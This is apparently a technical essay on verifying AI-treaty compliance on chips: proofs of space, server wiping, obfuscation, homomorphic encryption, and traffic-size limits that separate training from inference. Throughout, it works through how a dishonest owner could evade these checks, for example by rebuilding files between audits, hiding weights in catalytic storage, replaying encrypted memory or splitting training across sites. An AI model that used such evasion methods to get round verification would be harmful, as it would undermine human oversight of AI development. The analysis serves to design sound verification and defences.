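Bitcoin protects its ledger by requiring participants to perform computation. In 2015 Stefan Dziembowski and three others proposed requiring participants to dedicate disk space instead. In a proof of space, the prover first expands a short seed into a large file of labels, which takes a long time. The verifier later asks for a few randomly chosen labels and expects quick answers.

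*Proofs of Catalytic Space* (Pietrzak, 2019) restates the 2015 definition. A proof of space for N blocks is (N₀, N₁, T)-secure if a prover almost certainly fails when it keeps only N₀ blocks after the set-up and uses N₁ blocks of memory and T steps to answer. In Pietrzak's own version, a prover that keeps (1 − ε)N blocks fails unless it performs at least about N sequential steps, even with unlimited memory and many processors. The security proof for Ling Ren and Srinivas Devadas's earlier scheme gives no guarantee against a prover that keeps only half the file.

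Such a gap may be tolerable for cryptocurrency, but on AI chips the verifier worries about the half that the proof doesn't cover. A proof of space gives a lower limit, N₀, on the memory used for the file, and the verifier needs an upper limit on everything else. If the machine has S blocks, at most S − N₀ are left for anything else. A guarantee for half of a 100 GB memory therefore leaves up to 50 GB for secret work. As with the accounting of computing time, S has to come from inspecting the hardware.

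As with the slow table in the December 2025 note, a dishonest prover can delete the file and rebuild it just before an audit. If rebuilding takes a minute and audits happen every hour on the hour, the space is free for 59 minutes out of 60. Cryptocurrency designers can rely on the cost of rebuilding to deter this, because participants want to make money and keeping the file is normally cheaper. But an owner who wants to train a secret model might be willing to pay that cost, so a treaty verifier needs unpredictable audits as well as tight deadlines.

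Until recently, all known constructions of this type had security proofs only in the random oracle model. In August 2026, *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) replaced the idealised hash function with explicit assumptions. Ball and Guan observe that the prover's file must have a very short description and yet resist compression, which seems paradoxical. Both are possible because the prover has enough time to expand the description during the long set-up (T steps) but not during an audit (t steps).

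They express this with time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written K^t as before. A function f that turns a short seed x into N bits has (t, T) computational depth αN, with error ε, if it can finish within T steps and

Pr[K^t(f(x) | x) ≤ αN] ≤ ε

The slow table in the December 2025 note has to be a function of this kind. Hslow must make it impossible to store 1% less than the full table and still answer in time, which corresponds to an α of at least about 0.99 when t is the verifier's deadline.

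Ball and Guan build such functions by assuming that certain problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits may make lucky guesses. If one-way functions and efficient short proofs of ordinary computations also exist, a cheating prover must store nearly all N bits. A much weaker version adds only collision-resistant hashing and rules out only cheaters who store up to N^(1/c) bits, for some constant c. If c were 2, a prover who claimed to fill a trillion bits might need to store only slightly more than a million. Ball and Guan aim to show what is possible in principle, so the stronger result doesn't yet give an AI verifier practical parameters.

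### Full memory that is still useful

Pietrzak's main innovation shows that even a perfect proof of space would not establish that a disk holds nothing else. He wanted to avoid wasting a disk on random labels, so he looked for a way to store useful data in the same space. In his proof of catalytic space, named after catalytic computation, which uses borrowed memory, the prover combines each label with a piece of its own data by flipping the label's bits wherever the data has a 1. If the label is 1011 and the data is 0110, the prover stores 1101. To recover the data, the prover recomputes the label from the seed and compares it with the stored bits.

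The prover has to commit to its data first, and the labels depend on that commitment. Otherwise the prover could choose data identical to the labels, and the file would be all zeros and take up almost no space. Pietrzak proves that, with this precaution, the scheme is still a proof of space, even though the space now holds the prover's own data. In one variant, N bits of labels carry about N bits of useful data.

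So a protocol can meet the accepted definition of a proof of space while the prover loses almost no storage. Under a treaty, an owner could pause a secret training run, hide the partly trained weights in the labels, pass an audit that correctly establishes that the space is full, and recover the weights afterwards.

To stop this, the verifier has to choose the contents as well as their size. In an ordinary proof of space, the prover must produce the plain labels. An owner who had mixed data into the labels would have to recompute them before answering and would miss a tight deadline. Perito and Tsudik's protocol gives the owner even less opportunity, because it uses random data and the device has no seed from which to recompute it.

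Even for backups, Pietrzak wants to limit how useful the space can be. If a prover could read its hidden data quickly, it could use that data to answer the challenges of another proof of catalytic space, and so use the same disk space for both proofs. He therefore wants the data to be locked, meaning that reading any one block should take almost as much work as recovering everything. This would make the space useless as working memory but suitable for weights that the owner needs only after the audit. Quick access is an advantage in a related tool, the proof of replication, which shows that someone is keeping several copies of a customer's file. Pietrzak discusses locking only informally and leaves a full definition of proofs of catalytic space to future work.

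### Wiping an AI server

Amodo Design has tried to make erasure a practical check on AI hardware, using Bursuc and colleagues' method, in which the prover fills its memory with labels generated from a short seed. Ordinary operating systems make this difficult because they give programs virtual addresses instead of direct access to physical memory, move data to disk when memory runs short, and may shut down a program that uses too much. Amodo's engineers therefore put the wiping program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and removed everything else they could. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, an early version wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive.

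Speed is harder to achieve on a server. A cheating prover could delete any label that is easy to recompute, so the verifier can use only labels that take many steps to recompute. To fill 130 GiB, the prover needs about 4.4 billion such labels, but it must compute about 9.1 trillion and discard most of them. At 41 million hashes per second, this takes about 61 hours.

The engineers reduced the time by dividing the memory into small pieces, each with its own graph. The pieces can't be too small, because the method requires q < γ, where q is the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the deadline and γ is the number needed to recover one missing label. For a one-millisecond deadline, they calculated q = 40,900 for the server's processor and chose γ = 65,536. They scaled the resulting times from an H200 server to a GB200 tray, one of the shelves in a rack, to get the estimate of 43 minutes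 without disks.

The margin in this calculation is thin, since an owner with hardware 1.6 times as fast as the engineers assumed could recompute missing labels in time. A shorter deadline would help. samdorey describes one millisecond as a safe overestimate, because memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and fast networks add only microseconds. But one millisecond is also long enough for a helper up to 100 km away to hold the labels and respond for the tray. The verifier also has to wipe all connected machines at once, because the owner could otherwise move data between them ahead of the wipe.

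The machine time lost to wiping depends mostly on how often the verifier repeats it and whether the trays contain disks. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of the machine's time, and an hourly one 72%. The 24-hour estimate assumes 15 TB of disk in each tray, written at the speed the engineers measured on a single drive. Writing to several drives in parallel could shorten this, but they haven't tested it yet. They are also considering data centres that keep storage outside the trays, where the verifier would have to control the connection between the two.

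Some memory always goes unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system, drivers and cryptographic keys to carry out the wipe. samdorey expects this to total less than 1 GiB with a minimal version of Linux, but fitting in the drivers for the AI chips still needs work. A gibibyte could hold a model with about 500 million weights at two bytes each. Network switches also have memory, which the engineers don't yet know how to wipe. Solid-state drives keep spare capacity that the rest of the computer can't normally address, but an owner could reach it by reprogramming the drive's controller. If this reserve were 1% of a tray's 15 TB, it would hold 150 GB, about 140 times the target for all unwiped memory.

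## Can a machine do the allowed work without learning the steps in between?

Memory full of random data can't be used to run a model. The December 2025 note therefore proposes filling the memory with the approved model's own working data, encrypted under a key that the owner doesn't have, and running the model on that encrypted data. This would also solve a problem the note describes in its own definition, under which an honest owner breaks the rules by learning the activations of a middle layer.

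Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve this problem. They hide the prover's secrets from the verifier, but the prover still runs the model and sees every activation. The strict definition requires the steps of the computation to stay hidden from the party that carries it out. In the small two-layer network from earlier, the owner may learn the input (3, 1) and the output 2, but must never learn the middle layer's values (2, 0).

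### Working in encrypted memory

The note models the allowed task as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes its memory one small piece at a time by a fixed rule U. The verifier picks a secret permutation π, which turns each small block of memory into another block of the same length and which only someone with the key can reverse. The protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier applies π to every block of an all-zero memory and sends the result, which fills 99% of the owner's memory.
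2. The verifier sends an obfuscated program that takes encrypted data, reverses π, applies U once, and applies π again.
3. The owner runs this program repeatedly until the task is finished.
4. The owner sends back the entire memory. The verifier checks the result, perhaps with the help of a short proof of correctness that the computation itself produced.

In the two-layer network, the owner would start with an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 1. After some passes of the program, the owner would have an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 0, but would see only that some blocks had changed.

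The author conjectures that this protocol "basically" meets the note's definition with 1% of the memory free, but calls the analysis "very non-rigorous, and plausibly false". The author also expects the obfuscation to add enormous overhead, so the conjecture can only be about security.

The sketch also doesn't explain how data enters and leaves the encrypted memory. The input starts in readable form on the owner's machine, while the encrypted memory starts as zeros. At the end, only the verifier can decrypt the memory, so the owner never receives the reply. A usable version needs a program that accepts a readable prompt and releases a readable reply, but the owner could then try to make that program release something else.

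### Repeated blocks and old copies

The first step of the protocol fails if taken literally. With 16-byte blocks, 99 GB holds about 6.2 billion blocks, all the same string, π(0). The owner can store one copy and a count, leaving nearly all the memory free until the task starts to use it.

Repetition also reveals the middle layer. Suppose each number has its own block. The owner knows what an encrypted zero looks like, so after the first layer they can see that the second unit is zero. They can then tell that the first number in the prompt was larger, which y doesn't reveal.

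The verifier can keep the starting memory from compressing by encrypting each position with a different permutation, all derived from one key, so that zeros in different positions look unrelated. But the owner can still compare a block with the starting block in the same position, and if they match, the value is zero again. So the encryption has to depend on the time of writing as well as the position.

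The author suspects that the protocol needs "some salting", or mixing extra data into each block before encrypting it. The salt must make equal values look different at different positions and times, and it must make blocks invented by the owner detectable. Because the encryption is a permutation, every 16-byte string decrypts to something, so without a check the owner could feed the program random strings. A 64-bit check would catch nearly all of them, but it would take up half of each block. The task would then need twice the memory, which alone would use up the note's whole allowance for overhead. Larger blocks would waste less space, but the program would have to decrypt more data to change one number.

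An obfuscated program also can't generate randomness outside the owner's control, because the owner can rerun it with the same inputs. So it has to derive the salt from a hidden key, the position and the step number.

The owner could also save old encrypted blocks and reuse them, since the free 1% of the memory has room for about 60 million. Suppose one customer sends (3, 1) and another sends (1, 3). The owner saves the encrypted 3 from the first prompt and puts it in place of the 1 in the second. The program then works on (3, 3) and returns 0, the answer to a prompt that nobody sent. With enough such substitutions, the owner might make the program run a computation of the owner's choosing.

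A hash tree over the memory prevents such mixtures. The program keeps the root in its encrypted state and checks each block against it, which takes about 33 hashes per block for a memory of this size. But the program can't detect when the owner restores an earlier copy of everything, including the root. An owner could save the state just before the end of a prompt, try several endings, and keep only one for the final check. If the prompt changes only a few blocks, the owner needs to copy only those blocks. To stop this, the verifier has to send fresh messages during the run, or the machine needs a counter that the owner can't turn back.

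### What obfuscation can hide

The note would ideally assume virtual black-box obfuscation, but it acknowledges that this is impossible. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2001) defines it as obfuscation where anything someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also efficiently compute by submitting inputs to the original and reading the outputs.

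The idea behind the impossibility proof uses two programs. Program C returns a secret string β when given another secret string α, and otherwise returns 0. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has code for C, however well obfuscated, can run D on it and get 1. Someone who can only submit inputs to C almost certainly sees only zeros, because α is too long to guess. The code therefore always reveals something that submitting inputs would not. Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program whose original source code anyone can recover from any working version of it.

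These programs are contrived, but the result matters for the note's scheme. Barak and colleagues also construct encryption schemes that are secure in the usual sense, yet anyone who holds a program that encrypts with the key can recover the key. The note's obfuscated program encrypts with π, so an ordinary proof that π is secure isn't enough to show that the key stays hidden.

The note's fallback is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an iO-obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) constructs iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Two of them concern the difficulty of solving linear equations with errors in them. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions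 invented specifically for iO, and attackers broke several of those. iO now has a much better foundation, though a large quantum computer would break one of the four assumptions.

The definition of iO says nothing directly about hiding a key, so it isn't obvious that iO is enough for the note. Koppula, Lewko and Waters (2015), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation for Turing Machines with Unbounded Memory*, start from almost the same scheme. Their program checks a signature on the encrypted data, decrypts it, takes one step, re-encrypts the result and signs it. They remark that security would be fairly easy to prove with a virtual black box. With iO they needed several additions:

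- a special hash tree that commits the program to the whole memory, and that the proof can make impossible to cheat at one chosen location
- encryption keys that depend on the step at which the program writes each value
- a fixed order of movement through the memory, whatever the data

With these, the owner learns only the input, the output, the running time and the order of movement. The middle layer (2, 0) stays hidden. A fixed order adds little overhead for a model like Llama 3.3 70B, because it uses all its weights for every token.

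For a single known input, the proof loses only modest factors of security. A program that accepts any prompt is harder because the proof has to go through all possible inputs one by one, which loses a factor of 2^|x|, where |x| is the prompt's length in bits. A prompt of 128 tokens, at about 17 bits each, has 2,176 bits. The keys must be long enough to make up for a loss of 2²¹⁷⁶, and longer prompts need longer keys.

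The construction also works against the aim of filling the memory. Koppula and colleagues deliberately kept the obfuscated program short, however much memory the computation uses, so everything later written to memory can be computed from that short program and its input. The owner can therefore delete it all, use the space for secret training, and rebuild the memory by running the program again. The note's long starting memory prevents this only if the program does not write to a block until it has received a valid older version of that block.

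Even perfect obfuscation doesn't achieve the strict definition by itself. The owner knows the prompt, so if the model's weights are public, the owner can compute the middle layer separately, without obfuscation. Only a shortage of memory could prevent that.

### Homomorphic encryption and one-time programs

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer work on encrypted data without a key. A customer encrypts a prompt, the owner runs the model on the ciphertext, and the customer decrypts the reply. The owner doesn't learn the prompt, the activations, or the reply.

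This is more secrecy than the definition requires, since the owner is allowed to know y. The secrecy is hard to relax because whoever can decrypt y can usually decrypt h as well. Giving the owner the key would leave nothing hidden from them, and giving it to the verifier would let the verifier read every customer's conversations. An owner can also pose as a customer. An obfuscated program has the advantage that it could contain the key and release only the final reply.

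FHE doesn't restrict what else the machine does. The owner can run any program on the encrypted data, and can use spare memory and time for ordinary unencrypted training.

One-time programs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2008, hide the steps in another way and can run on only one input. The usual method gives every wire in a circuit two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1. An AND gate becomes a table with four locked entries:

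| Keys that open the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A₀ and B₀ | C₀ |
| A₀ and B₁ | C₀ |
| A₁ and B₀ | C₀ |
| A₁ and B₁ | C₁ |

The verifier shuffles the entries. An owner who holds A₁ and B₀ can open exactly one entry, which gives C₀, but no label shows that C₀ stands for 0. Only the keys on the final output wires have labels. For the input wires, a small tamper-proof device stores both keys for each bit, releases one, and destroys the other. Restoring an old state doesn't bring back the destroyed key, so the owner can't run the computation again on another input.

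The owner learns y for one input, plus whatever follows from knowing that input and the circuit. The tables would take up a lot of memory, but the owner can free space during the run by deleting each table after use. The scheme also depends on hardware the owner cannot open, and rival states may not agree on who should make that hardware.

### Costs against the twofold limit

Of these tools, FHE comes closest to the note's twofold limit on time and memory, and the best measurements are recent. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the first stage of Llama 3 8B, in which the model reads the prompt, on 128 encrypted tokens. This took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

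THEMIS, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), is 4.51 times as fast as an older system that took 1,651.9 seconds in the same test, so it takes about six minutes. An H100 can read the model's 16 GB of weights in about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes about as long or less, so an ordinary run should need no more than about 10 milliseconds. The slowdown is therefore on the order of 10,000 times, not including writing a reply.

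Encrypted inference also needs a lot of memory. The full title of *Cerium* (2025), another framework with an encrypted version of Llama 3 8B, calls such inference "terabyte-scale".

The overhead is falling quickly. A much smaller language model, BERT-Base, ran in 24.6 seconds on an A100, an older type of chip (You et al.). An earlier system had reported 602 seconds. Two or three more improvements of that size would reduce a 10,000-fold overhead to nearly twofold. But part of this gain came from using the hardware better, and gains of that kind can't continue indefinitely.

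One-time programs would be far too big to run a large language model. Generating one token with Llama 3.3 70B requires about 70 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. At 300 gates for each pair and 32 bytes per gate, the tables for one token would take up more than 600 terabytes. Sending them at the note's 0.1 GB per second would take over two months, and the next token would need new tables.

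Obfuscation is further away still, though in theory the size of an obfuscated program has fallen a lot. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), early constructions turned a program of size s into one of size about s^10.92, and later ones reduced this to s⁵. Even at s⁵, a program of a thousand gates becomes one of 10¹⁵. For some programs, the obfuscated size is now almost proportional to the size of the original program and of a proof that the security argument needs. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, gets the obfuscated program below twice the size of the original for a large class of programs. That would satisfy the note's limit on program size, but the result doesn't bound the running time in the same way.

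Existing implementations of iO handle only tiny circuits. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter article, describes the work of Machina iO, a team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE research group that is trying to build usable iO. It reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. A function of four bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a printed list of its 16 answers would hide its workings perfectly. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap for 2026 sets a goal of 64 or more bits.

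*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes one of the worst bottlenecks in iO but still describes iO as "far from practical". It estimates that the improved step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program. If that step took a billionth of a second, the whole run would take over 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 million billion years.

Even a perfect obfuscator with no overhead would not be enough for the scheme as the note describes it, because decrypting and re-encrypting a number takes far more work than adding or multiplying it. To make up for this, the program would have to do a lot of arithmetic for each decryption. The note suggests specialising in matrix multiplication, which helps because, for two n × n matrices, the arithmetic grows with n³ and the encryption only with n².

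Suppose that encrypting or decrypting a 16-byte block takes 500 simple operations, and that an H100's matrix circuits are ten times as fast as the ordinary units that would do the encryption. The two kinds of work then take equal time when n is about 1,000, which just meets the twofold limit. Each run of the obfuscated program would take in two tables of a million numbers each, or 32 million bits at 16 bits per number, while the current goal is inputs of 64 bits.

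| Method | What the owner still learns | Capacity left for other work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Every step | All that was spare before | Minutes per proof for a large model |
| The note's scheme, with ideal obfuscation | Input, output, running time, order of memory access | 1% of the memory, if the repairs work | No working version |
| iO with a short program | The same | Nearly all the memory, by deleting and rebuilding | Six hours and 50 GB for four bits |
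| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing about the encrypted data | All that was spare before | About 10,000 times an ordinary run |
| One-time program | The output for one input | All that was spare before, plus used tables | Over 600 TB per token |

### What the secrecy would buy

The best argument for hiding the intermediate steps is that nobody then has to judge whether they are harmless. A simulation definition with full-trace leakage requires that judgment. Activations carry more information than the replies do, and a developer could use them to train another model to imitate the approved one. Encryption would prevent this and other uses that nobody has thought of. It would also protect non-public weights, for instance if one state's chips ran another state's model.

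The argument is much weaker for an openly published model like Llama 3.3 70B, because anyone can download the weights and record the activations on a machine outside the treaty's reach. Accepting a 10,000-fold overhead would hide values that the owner can get elsewhere, though not in the same quantity.

The secrecy would also make the service worse and possibly less safe. Engineers couldn't find faults by looking at activations, and monitoring tools that search activations for warning signs would stop working. An owner who can't read prompts or replies can't check them for attempts to build weapons. The owner could put some checks inside the encrypted computation, which would add overhead, but would have to choose them in advance. Hardware faults would also matter more. A flipped bit that would usually change one number slightly in an ordinary run garbles a whole block of encrypted memory,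 and would stop a program that checks its memory against a hash tree.

A more basic objection is that the note itself offers an alternative, in which American and Chinese technicians set up the chips together in Greenland. Suppose there are 100,000 chips, eight to a server, and a pair of technicians needs four hours per server. Twenty-five pairs could finish in about a year, and the chips would then run at full speed. With homomorphic encryption at the measured overhead, the same chips would do the work of about ten.

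Joint installation also addresses the only-allowed guarantee more directly. Both sides know what software the machine started with, and neither has to define what it means to compute a middle layer. It doesn't matter which intermediate results the honest software obtains.

After installation, the technicians would still have to return together to replace failed chips and install security updates, and someone would have to guard the machines between visits. Either state might know of a software flaw that lets it take control remotely. The Chinese technician would probably be installing the model on American-designed chips and would have to trust that they contain no hidden functions. States may also refuse to ship their most valuable computers to an island that neither of them controls. Cryptography has an advantage in these respects, because the machines could stay at home and a proof doesn't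 depend on guards. That advantage is limited, because the note's scheme also fails if the owner has undeclared memory or a second computer, and only an inspection can rule those out.

Some options lie between Greenland and obfuscation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* covers equipment that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would need large investments in equipment.

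*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the same design for existing data centres, points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug. If the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if the owner can excuse any violation as a bug, the checks won't deter cheating. The article recommends testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical.

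For a published model, joint installation or added monitoring equipment is clearly the better choice today. Encrypted computation makes the most sense where the owner must not see the weights, but tamper-resistant hardware is an alternative there. That hardware is much faster, but both states would have to trust it.

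## Can forbidden work be defined by its size and structure?

The definitions tried so far start from the allowed task and treat anything beyond it as suspect. A treaty meant only to stop the training of powerful models could instead describe the forbidden work and allow everything else. An owner then wouldn't have to hide a middle layer or justify a weather simulation. But the treaty would have to define training in terms that a verifier can check on a machine, even if the machine's owner wants to deceive the verifier.

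### Judging a program by its content

The obvious approach is to read the program. Suppose the verifier has a computer it trusts, which repeats some of the owner's recorded work, so the verifier can see exactly which program ran. The verifier then needs a classifier, a procedure that labels any program as "training" or "not training".

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a perfect classifier for properties that depend on what a program computes rather than on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether that program has the property.

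No classifier can correctly decide, for every program, whether it trains a model. For any program P, one can build a program Q that runs P, discards the result, and then trains a model. Q reaches the training step only if P eventually stops. A perfect classifier could therefore tell whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds because it depends on programs that may run forever, while a treaty covers what chips do in a limited period. A verifier can find out what a program does in a month by running it for a month. The practical difficulties are the cost of running it and recognising a trained model in the output, since the owner may have encrypted the model or described it as something else.

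A verifier can also avoid the theorem by restricting the programming language. For example, it could accept only programs written in StableHLO, a standard format that describes a neural network computation as a graph of operations, and limit how many operations may follow one another, so that every accepted program stops. Alternatively, it could reject any program it can't classify, though this would cause some false alarms for honest owners.

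Baker and colleagues suggest a restriction of this kind for training that an owner has declared. The code has to split into separate functions that follow the usual pattern of training:

g_i = ∇L(f(X_i))

W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

Here W_i stands for the weights after i steps, f for the network with those weights, X_i for a batch of data, L for the measure of error, and g_i for the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight. The update rule u has to be simple, perhaps under 10,000 characters of Python, so that an owner who has hidden finished weights in the training data can't simply copy them into the model. This limit makes it harder to disguise other work as training. It helps less against disguising training as other work, because a single training step is also a short graph, made up largely of the same matrix multiplications as inference.

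Simple technical markers don't separate training from inference either. Some people have expected training to need more precise numbers than inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this marker unreliable, since at least one company, Inflection AI, has trained a large language model with 8-bit numbers. The paper describes monitoring the chip's memory as more promising, because training has to change the weights repeatedly, and predicts that this will be feasible within three years.

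*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes every workload more generally, as turning input data into output data. A monitoring processor next to the chip would issue receipts for these steps. Someone then has to translate the receipts into the claims a treaty covers, such as "this was inference", which brings back the problem of classification. But the sizes of the inputs and outputs, and the amount of computation between them, need no translation.

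### Compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* builds a definition from these quantities. The starting point is a complete record of the traffic in and out of the machines. A workload is compartmentalized if this traffic divides into pairs, each with an input x and an output y, that all meet three limits:

- x has at most A bytes.
- y has at most B bytes.
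- A program fixed in advance turns x into y with at most C operations.

The owner commits to the fixed program, including the model's weights, with a hash at the start. The verifier only has to establish that the recorded outputs follow from the recorded inputs within the limits, which it can do by having some of the outputs recomputed. It doesn't have to read the program, so the owner can keep the weights secret.

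This is close to the earlier definition of what a machine has worked out, which used time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, but the burden of proof now falls on the owner. The verifier no longer has to rule out every short program for a forbidden result. Instead, the owner has to show that each output has a short description, and can do so by producing the input. The unproven assumption is now that frontier training can't meet the limits.

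That claim rests on the very large difference in size between a long request and a training run. A token takes about two bytes, so a request of a million tokens is about 2 MB. One of the paper's authors compares this with a training run on a trillion tokens, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than a modern one. Reproducing the final model from the fixed program would require all trillion tokens, or 2 TB, which is a million times the input of the long request. At the usual estimates of two operations per weight per token for inference and six for training, the computation is about three million times as large.

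The owner could try to cut the training run into a million steps, each on a million tokens, so that no step uses more data than an ordinary request. But inference and training differ in what they have to remember. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) writes inference as y = f_θ(x), with fixed weights θ, and a training step as

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η g_t

where g_t is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. The next step can't begin without θ_(t+1), which the fixed program doesn't contain. So the weights, together with the running averages that most training methods keep for each weight, have to count as part of the input.

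| Job | Data it needs besides the fixed program | Compared with a long request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a request of a million tokens | 2 MB | 1 |
| Train on a trillion tokens in one job | 2 TB | 1 million |
| Do one training step on a million tokens | 10–20 TB of training state | 5–10 million |

The 10 to 20 TB figure is the author's estimate for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Cutting the run into small steps makes the problem worse, because each step exceeds the input limit by more than the whole run does.

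Including the state in each job would break the size limits, so an owner could instead have each job recompute it from the beginning. Step 1,000 would then require computing all 1,000 steps, and the run would hit the compute limit C almost at once. To stay within both the size and compute limits, a training method would need a state about a million times smaller. The paper argues that frontier training cannot do this, even with algorithms designed to deceive the verifier.

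### What the three limits leave open

Inference can move much more data than the table suggests. While a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3.3 70B, this cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. If the owner moves the cache to another machine, the traffic is far above 2 MB. But the model can rebuild the cache from the text of the conversation, which takes up only 0.2 MB. This meets the definition, which requires only that a small input be sufficient, even if more data went over the cable. The limit C must be large enough to cover the rebuilding. No comparable shortcut is known for training state.

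If the owner divides the traffic into pairs afterwards, they can search for a division that hides something. A rule fixed beforehand, such as treating each conversation as one pair, leaves less room for this.

The position of the recording devices matters even more. If they record only what crosses the outer wall of a data centre, the owner could complete a whole training run inside while sending out only ordinary replies, and that traffic would satisfy all three limits. The devices therefore have to sit between small groups of chips, such as the racks in which chips share fast connections, so that the traffic from training on many racks has to pass through them.

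The owner will also sometimes want to replace the fixed program, to correct a fault or install a new version of the model. Each replacement can bring in terabytes of new weights. The size limits don't show where those weights came from, so the treaty needs separate rules on how often an owner may replace the program and what evidence must come with each replacement. The limits also don't identify the model, so unless the treaty requires the owner's commitment to match an approved model, an owner could commit to an unlisted one at the start and run it for years without breaking the limits.

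### Training that is small enough

The size gap is widest when someone trains a whole frontier model from scratch, and narrows if they only adapt part of an existing one. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each with tables of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers. Adapting one such table in every layer this way takes as few as 1.3 million numbers, or 2.6 MB. The training state, which usually also includes running averages, is then about 8 MB.

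That is still above 2 MB, but honest owners may need a higher limit. Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification methods, estimates in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* that image inputs take 50 to 150 bytes per token. To let customers send a million tokens' worth of images, the limit would have to be at least 50 MB, which is several times the size of the small adaptation. A verifier could close this gap by checking that the fixed program contains no training code, but then it would have to read and classify the program after all.

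How much this matters depends on what small adaptations can do. As noted earlier, an approved fine-tuning job that takes a model over the capability limit meets the only-allowed guarantee but breaks the nothing-forbidden one. Compartmentalization doesn't catch such a job if the change is small enough. The paper's claim is about frontier training, so a treaty meant to forbid fine-tuning too needs another check.

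Spreading a training run over many sites is a more serious problem for such definitions, because it defeats rules that look for large clusters. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), training methods that need little communication can make the computation and traffic at each site look just like work unrelated to AI. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes a language model called Covenant 72B, which about 20 separate participants, each with eight B200 chips, trained on some 1.1 trillion tokens. A rule against clusters of more than a thousand chips would not have covered any of them. The model's developers say it performs competitively with models trained in one place on similar or larger compute budgets.

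Compartmentalization would have caught the training of Covenant 72B. The participants compressed their updates about 146-fold and exchanged them only every 30 steps, but the model has 72 billion weights, so each update was still about 2 GB, a thousand times the size of a long text request. Each update also depended on roughly a terabyte of training state that the participant had kept from earlier steps. Covenant 72B is far below the frontier, so the gap between updates and text requests should be larger for a frontier model, though better compression would reduce it. Nobody has published much about training a frontier model across thousands of sites with very little communication, and the comparison may change in a few years.

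Lucid Computing's own proposal defines the training it wants to prevent by size alone, as the training of models strictly larger than those a site may serve. It would divide a data centre into pods just big enough to serve the largest permitted model, limit each pod's traffic, and send customers' requests to pods at random, so that pods can't easily pass data to one another. The design, which the company had not yet built when it published the brief, would not require anyone to recompute anything. However, the proposal expressly excludes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning inside one pod, and training any model that fits into a pod.

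A single pod could train a large model, even with a restricted connection. The brief's example pod has 72 chips and 13.5 TB of fast memory. At the brief's lowest figure of 8 bytes of training state per weight, it could hold a model with 1.7 trillion weights. At the training speed the brief assumes, it could train a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens in about seven weeks. The 4 TB of training data could arrive through the restricted connection in nine hours.

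The size of a computation also doesn't determine the capability it produces. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule on the number of training operations may not achieve its aim of preventing dangerous abilities, and that violations become easier as chips and algorithms improve. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a limit set today would in three years allow a model that now takes eight times as much computation to train. Whoever sets A, B and C would have to lower them regularly, while customers with longer conversations and more video would be asking to raise them.

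### When "inference" changes

Today's language models mostly keep their weights fixed while they serve customers, but future services might adjust a model's weights to learn from each user's work. The customer and the seller would still consider this inference, but each reply would depend on a state that the fixed program doesn't contain. Small adjustments could count as part of the input. A service that changed the whole model every night could not meet the limits, so its owner would have to abandon it or get the rules changed.

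Because the definition doesn't use the word "inference", a company can't make training legal by renaming it. But the definition also catches harmless work. A climate simulation that runs for a month carries a large state from each step to the next, much as training does. If it is too big for one rack, the traffic between racks will break the limits. Baker and colleagues list some ways to deal with ordinary scientific computing in an AI data centre. The owner could move it to chips that aren't specialised for AI, use a neural network for the same task, or agree with the verifier on a separate check. If the work isn't sensitive, the owner could show it to the inspectors.

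Ordinary inference can also produce training data for someone else's training run. The three limits apply to each job, but nothing limits how many jobs the owner runs. A million replies of a million tokens each would all be within the limits, and together they would form a trillion-token training set. At Lucid Computing's estimate of 100,000 output tokens per second per pod, 100 pods could produce this in little more than a day. The collection of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens mentioned earlier would take about 80,000 such replies.

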